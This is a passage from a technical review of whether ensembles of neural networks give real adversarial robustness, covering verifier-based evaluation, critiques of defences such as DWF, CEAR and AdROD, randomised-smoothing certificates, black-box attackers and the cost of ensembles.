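For very small networks, a program called a verifier can determine with certainty whether an adversarial example exists. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* joined two networks side by side on a shared input and used a verifier to search for a perturbation within ε that made both wrong. The verifier either found one or proved that none existed, unless it ran out of time.

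The study trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten on pictures of clothing, each with a single hidden layer of 30 units. It tested every pair of networks that shared a dataset on 200 images at six budgets, for a total of 108,000 searches.

| Dataset | Verifier | Best gradient attack | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16,826 | 5,574 | 33% |
| Clothing | 33,152 | 22,129 | 67% |
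| Both | 49,978 | 27,703 | 55% |

The gradient attack missed nearly half of the cases in which one perturbation could fool both networks. In one group of five networks trained on digits, the attack found a shared failure for an average pair in 17% of searches, while the verifier found one in 45%. An evaluator relying on the attack would have greatly overestimated the networks' diversity.

These networks had no defence, so deliberately hidden gradients can't explain the gap. The attacks were adaptations of the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version, and typically took a few seconds. Better attacks would probably have missed fewer adversarial examples. The figures also don't measure robust accuracy, because an input that fools two members doesn't necessarily fool the ensemble.

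Exact search does not scale well. About 1% of searches on pairs of digit networks timed out after two hours, while 35% of searches on full five-member ensembles timed out after 24 hours. An evaluator could still train a miniature version of a defence, small enough for a verifier to search exactly, and measure how much their attack misses.

### "Divided We Fall"

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, propose a defence, DWF, that combines nine ResNet-18 networks, which they call experts. They first train one expert on clean images, four on single-step adversarial examples and four on PGD examples, then train all nine together. A small gating network looks at the image and gives each expert a weight wᵢ(x), and the weights add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the experts' logits:

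z(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · zᵢ(x)

On CIFAR-10, DWF classified 91.2% of clean images correctly. At ε = 8/255, it kept 64.2% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and three restarts, compared with 58.1% for a single ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. Meymani and Razavi-Far give three reasons why hidden gradients cannot explain this result.

The attack differentiates through the whole system, including the gating network, so no gradients are missing because of a non-differentiable step. They could still be misleading. Athalye and colleagues note that even differentiable operations can produce gradients that fail to lead to a high loss, and the denoisers that Boytsov and colleagues studied were fully differentiable but still defeated AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The gate's softmax can also saturate, and the gradient would then hardly show that a small change to the image could shift the weight to a weaker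 expert.

DWF also uses no randomness when it classifies an image, so EOT would change nothing. This rules out the problem that PNI had, but it also means that the DWF paper's "adaptive" attack, PGD with a single EOT sample, is ordinary PGD.

Their remaining argument is that accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger, which they consider inconsistent with gradient masking. Accuracy fell from 65.5% with ten steps to 64.4% with 50 and 64.2% in the longest test. This suggests that PGD has nearly converged, though possibly on the wrong perturbations. PNI passed a similar check. For larger budgets, their only evidence comes from the single-step attack, under which accuracy fell from 82.8% at ε = 0.01 to 41.2% at ε = 0.09. They used the same attacks in training, and Gomes's results show that a single-step attack can reveal little about a network trained on single-step examples.

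A more direct reason for doubt is that their own baselines, seven undefended CIFAR-10 networks and an ordinary ResNet-18, kept between 37% and 46% accuracy under the longest PGD attack. In Gomes's tests, 25 steps of PGD at the same budget reduced undefended networks to 0% accuracy. An attack that can't break an undefended network is too weak to show whether a defended one is robust. The attack could have been weak because the probabilities were saturated or because the code applies the budget after rescaling the pixel values.

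Accuracy also levelled off before falling sharply for another baseline, an earlier mixture of experts called ADVMoE. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy was 43.3% after 30 steps and 42.7% after 50, but 8.3% after 100. A drop that sudden may itself be due to a coding error, but either way, an evaluator who stopped at 50 steps would have missed it.

Meymani and Razavi-Far left black-box attacks for future work, reasoning that white-box attacks are stronger. That is true of the best white-box attack, but the one an evaluator uses may be weak, and comparing it with black-box attacks can help reveal this. Meymani and Razavi-Far also reported no results for AutoAttack or for attacks on individual experts.

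DWF probably has some real robustness, since eight of its nine experts began with adversarial training. Before estimating how much, an evaluator should repair the attack until it breaks the undefended ResNet-18. The evaluator could then try a margin loss, Square Attack and attacks on each expert, including some that hold the gate's weights fixed.

### Why a standard benchmark is only a minimum

Running AutoAttack would settle some of these doubts. It works well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as robust only if it survived them all. The resulting scores were just 0.07 to 0.99 points lower than AutoAttack's.

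The largest difference was for a model labelled "Mixing", apparently the only one of the ten that combines several networks. The choice of loss also mattered most for this model. PGD reduced its accuracy to 75.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 69.5% with the margin loss, while the gap for the other nine was about 2 points or less. On ImageNet, the gap was nearly 8 points for a mixing model and at most 1.4 for the others. Two models are not much evidence, but they fit the pattern we would expect if a joint cross-entropy loss is a poor guide for attacking a combination of networks.

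Scionis and colleagues built collections of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, which gives accuracy at every budget instead of just one. They chose the attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Under ℓ2, the largest collection matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget, and accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average than with AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack is therefore hard to improve on under ℓ∞, the setting most benchmarks use.

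A defence that ranks first at the standard perturbation budget may not rank first at a slightly larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

Small gaps on these models are weak evidence about defences that hide their gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their collections contain only gradient-based attacks and don't faithfully evaluate such defences. An attack designed for Ensemble Everything Everywhere lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50 points below AutoAttack's figure. Designers also know in advance which attacks a fixed benchmark contains, and may end up tuning a defence to resist those attacks in particular. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but if accuracy stays high, the evaluator still has to design an attack for whatever is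 unusual about the defence.

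## What protection do mismatched ensembles still give?

A defender might claim that mismatched members leave fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, that they make those examples harder to find, or that examples made on models outside the ensemble transfer to its members less often. If fewer adversarial examples exist, the ensemble is more robust even against an attacker who knows everything about it. The other two effects protect it only from attackers with limited knowledge or resources.

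### Do fewer adversarial examples exist?

Some mismatched ensembles are more robust at small perturbation budgets. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of eight DVERGE members kept 55.6% robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 under the strongest attack. In the linear model, averaging the logits of M members can increase the distance from an input to the decision boundary by a factor of up to √M. But most mismatched ensembles without adversarial training have almost no robust accuracy left at ε = 0.02. At the usual budget of ε = 8/255, a defender needs adversarial training, so disagreement between members is useful there only if it adds robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

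Yu and colleagues tested adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that averaged their members' probabilities, with ε = 0.03. Under the MORA attack, robust accuracy was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight, so adding members did not help. The best of these scores is about the same as the 42.4% that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured for a single small adversarially trained network at ε = 8/255.

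*Strength in Numbers* reports a more favourable result for ensembles without a diversity penalty. It trained two wide ResNets as if they were one network, attacking their averaged prediction and then training both on the resulting image. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 after 500 PGD steps.

| Model | Relative size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2 | 2% |
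| One adversarially trained network | 1 | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network | about 2 | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 2 | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 2 | 52% |

Training the pair together raised accuracy under attack by 5 points over either alternative of the same size. Going from two members to four gave no clear benefit, since both ensembles scored 52% under 20 steps of PGD. The strongest attacks in the paper reduced the four-member ensemble's accuracy to 49.7%, or 48.7% when it averaged logits. These tests predate AutoAttack and MORA, so the 5-point advantage may be partly due to a weak attack.

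The four members had learned different parts of the task. Individually, they classified between 49% and 79% of unaltered images correctly, and between 24% and 44% under attack. The ensemble classified 88% of unaltered images correctly, and about 50% under attack. Adversarially training the whole ensemble can therefore produce useful disagreement between members, without any term that pushes their gradients apart.

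*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect two networks to do better than one. It considers "ambiguous pairs", two similar inputs from different classes. Adversarial training flattens the loss surface, so a network that classifies one input correctly tends to give the other the same label. The theorem assumes that this happens at least 42.5% of the time, that the network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and that the curvature of its loss is bounded. Under these assumptions, averaging two networks gives a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than using one. For example, if one network gives the true class 80% and the other gives it 45%, the average is 62.5%, so the ensemble is right.

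However, the theorem applies to error on a fixed set of inputs. It doesn't account for an attacker who chooses a new perturbation after seeing the ensemble, so it doesn't directly describe robust accuracy. It better explains how an ensemble can recover some of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training. Deng and Mu also propose a training method, iGAT, which generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and distributes them among its members. They report that iGAT improves existing ensemble defences by up to 17%, but because it trains on adversarial examples, this gain doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

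The highest scores come from large-scale adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 is a single very large network, which classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack. It beats the eight-member DVERGE ensemble on both measures, despite facing about three times the perturbation. The difference in size makes this a poor test of ensembles, but a defender choosing among existing models would have little reason to pick DVERGE.

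Combining models seems to help with ordinary accuracy. On average, the 98 robust models fall 12.0 points short of the best undefended classifier. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, has the smallest shortfall, at 4.3 points.

Larger single networks are unlikely to solve the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs. Humans score only about 90% on these attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label.

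### How noise can give a proof

Randomised smoothing certifies a lower bound on robust accuracy by replacing a classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives class A to a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. At σ = 0.25, a vote share of 84% gives a radius of 0.25, and 97.7% gives 0.50.

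The proof uses no gradients and is based on the most fragile classifier that could produce the observed share. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. If a share p of the cloud lies on A's side of this boundary, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. The attacker must therefore move the cloud at least that far to reduce A's share to half.

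In practice, the evaluator estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With 100,000 unanimous draws and 99.9% confidence, the evaluator can establish only that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

Ensembles can enlarge the radius by making the votes more consistent. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, attribute the gain to the lower variance of an averaged output under noise. Suppose the members' margins vary across the noisy copies like bell curves with the same mean and spread, and any two have a correlation of ρ. With two classes, averaging the logits of M members multiplies the radius by

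√( M / (1 + (M−1)ρ) )

This is the linear model's formula with the cosine replaced by a correlation, which equals the cosine when the members are linear. At ρ = 0.7, five members increase the radius by 15%, and adding more members cannot raise the increase above 20%.

Horváth and colleagues measured gains of a similar size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) extends the analysis to members trained by different methods, and argues that mixing them can also lower the variance. These certified gains are the strongest evidence that disagreement between members can give real robustness, because they don't depend on any particular attack.

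The certified radii are small, though. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a certificate needs at least that ℓ2 radius to cover all such perturbations. A radius of 0.5 covers only ℓ∞ perturbations up to about 2.3/255.

### Which part of CEAR carries the guarantee?

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines a smoothing certificate with techniques for hiding gradients. Its ensemble has five networks, each trained on images with a different amount of noise. The training labels are softened probabilities from a teacher network, as in defensive distillation but at lower temperatures. At test time, CEAR adds more noise to the input so that attackers see only noisy logits. This is intended to obfuscate gradients. CEAR then combines the networks' outputs by a geometric median or by a weighted average that favours networks with higher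 certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a proved radius of at least R. The CIFAR-10 results below compare CEAR with a single smoothed network and with SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020).

| Model | σ = 0.25, R = 0.5 | σ = 1, R = 1 | σ = 1, R = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
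| Single network | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| SWEEN | 46% | 16% | 6% |
| CEAR, weighted average | 49% | 20% | 10% |

SWEEN gets most of the improvement at R = 0.5 without CEAR's additions. The last column comes closest to the usual ℓ∞ budget, and CEAR certifies only one image in ten there. With that much noise, it also classifies just 47% of unaltered images correctly. (The results contain at least one error: on another dataset, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows, which is impossible by definition.)

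The certified radius depends only on the vote share and σ, the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Training and the combination rule can help by raising the vote share, but hiding the gradient contributes nothing, because the certificate already covers an attacker with perfect gradients. The extra noise also adds little to the smoothing noise. On CIFAR-10, it raises the total standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.252, because its own is only 0.03. The guarantee applies only to the vote over many noisy copies of an image, so a system that classifies each image from a single noisy pass doesn't have it.

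Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks at ε = 0.03 succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR and 97% of the time against the single network. But they attacked the single network directly, while for CEAR they made each example on one member and transferred it to the others. An attack on the whole ensemble could succeed much more often, so the comparison doesn't show that the noisy logits work.

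### Attackers without the weights

The best argument for hidden gradients is that most real attackers lack white-box access. Someone trying to fool a commercial image filter can't see its weights, may pay for every query and may lose the account after too many odd requests. A defence that raises the number of queries from 1,000 to 100,000 could make that attacker give up, even if it removes no adversarial examples. Boytsov and colleagues' random draw from three ordinary networks, which largely withstood Square Attack, is some evidence for this.

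Attackers who train a substitute can avoid most of these queries. Mahmood and colleagues gave such attackers between 1% and 100% of the defence's training images and let them query the defence for labels. The attacks worked slightly better against ADP than against an undefended network on CIFAR-10, and about equally well against both on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The ensemble based on error-correcting codes also did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, except against the attacker with 1% of the data. On Fashion-MNIST, it did about 7 points better than no defence on average.

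Mahmood and colleagues chose ADP because, if its training reduced transfer between members, attacks built on a substitute model might fail too. ADP may have done poorly because the attacker copies the ensemble's combined output, so it matters little whether adversarial examples transfer between members.

There is better evidence that attacks made on outside models transfer poorly to DVERGE, but its score roughly halved when the attacker trained the surrogate models the same way. Adversarial training has a larger effect. *Strength in Numbers* made adversarial examples on two ordinary networks and tested them on other models. Accuracy was 26% for one ordinary network and 22% for two, but 81% for one adversarially trained network and 85% for two trained together. The adversarially trained models scored 84% and 87% on unaltered images, so most of the second network's 4-point gain under attack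 reflects better accuracy in general.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) found that attacks on network intrusion detection succeeded 3% of the time against an adversarially trained ensemble, compared with 25% against adversarially trained models on average and 56% against undefended ones. However, the ensemble used LightGBM, the most robust of the single models, which on its own had a robustness score of 0.95 after adversarial training, against an average of 0.80. Much of the ensemble's advantage may therefore come from choosing the best model rather than from combining several.

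### A new ensemble for every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed case for a defence that changes faster than an attacker can respond. It protects a self-driving car's object detector, which finds and labels things like stop signs in each camera frame, against printed patches that an attacker sticks on objects to hide them. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for other networks, generates ten new detectors from random noise for every frame. Each detector also learns to read images with its own shuffling of the pixels.

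The table gives the success rates of patches made against the undefended detector, so it measures transfer.

| Target | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Adversarial training protected stop signs, the objects it had prepared for, as well as AdROD did, but it protected other objects much less well. AdROD had trained only on ordinary images and protected all three types of object. It also worked outdoors, where a printed patch hid a stop sign from it in 2.5% of frames. In a separate test on another vehicle, AdROD lowered a patch's success rate from 75.9% to 31.0%.

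AdROD's combination rule makes it harder to hide a sign. It keeps any confident detection by any member, along with uncertain ones on which the members disagree strongly, so a patch must hide the sign from nearly all the detectors. An attacker can often fool a classifier ensemble by fooling only a minority of its members. The same rule should make it easier to make the ensemble detect a sign that isn't there, since misleading one detector may be enough. Wu and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.

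They also tested attackers who know everything except the random noise. These attackers generated their own detectors and optimised one patch against the average loss of those detectors and the original detector. The results below are for an attacker with access to the hypernetwork.

| Generated detectors used by the attacker | Success against the original detector | Success against AdROD |
|---|---|---|
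| 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 15.3% |

Hiding an object from more detectors is harder, as Wu and colleagues conclude, but averaging over more draws should usually improve a patch against a random ensemble, not weaken it. The patch also became much weaker against the original detector, even though that detector was part of the average. This suggests that the attack got stuck, perhaps because the detectors' gradients conflicted, which makes joint losses unreliable. The 25.7% is therefore a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker could achieve. A better test would weight the detectors separately, run the attack for longer or start from the successful two-detector patch.

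### An attack needs to be worked out only once

Raising the cost of an attack helps less when the attacker can reuse the work. Let F be the one-off cost of developing an attack, v the further cost of each input and n the number of inputs. The average cost per input is

F/n + v

Hidden gradients mostly raise F, the one-time effort of developing an attack. Hashemi and colleagues' substitute models for thermometer encoding took 320,000 queries to train, which looks prohibitive for one image, but spread over 10,000 images it is 32 queries each. A patch that works on one stop sign can go on every stop sign in a city, and once somebody publishes the code for an attack, F is close to zero for everyone else. Language-model agents also lower F, since they can already break some published defences.

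A defender can raise v more directly by limiting queries, returning only labels or blocking suspicious accounts. These measures work with any model and don't interfere with testing it. Changing the model often, as AdROD does, prevents an attacker from perfecting an attack on one fixed set of weights, but the attacker can still prepare a patch that works on most of the models the system could generate.

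A defender who relies on inflated robustness scores may reject a better model or allow the system to be used where its true failure rate would be unacceptable. Hidden gradients can also weaken adversarial training, as they seem to have done with k-winners-take-all and thermometer encoding. A defence that only makes attacks take more queries or computing time is still worth having if its designers say that this is all it does, and measure that increase instead of reporting it as robust accuracy.

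### The price of running M models

An ensemble that runs every member also requires more computation from the defender on every input, whether or not anyone is attacking. CEAR's five networks took 162 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 33 seconds for one network. Certifying an image multiplies that work by the number of noisy copies the ensemble has to classify.

AdROD with ten detectors takes 13.1 times as long as the original detector. On a computer built for vehicles, this cuts the speed from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A faster mode starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It adds 3% to the running time when there is no attack and averages 13.9 frames a second during one. In this mode, the patch succeeded in 5.8% of frames outdoors, up from 2.5%. In simulation at 40 km/h, the car occasionally missed a stop sign because the ensemble started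 too late.

Adversarial training doesn't make a given network slower to run, but it lowers ordinary accuracy. Bunzel reports an average drop of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with undefended networks of the same or similar design. A defender with twice the computation available could use a wider network or add a second member. In *Strength in Numbers*, adding a second member gave 5 points more robust accuracy than widening the network, provided that both members were trained together against attacks on their combined output.
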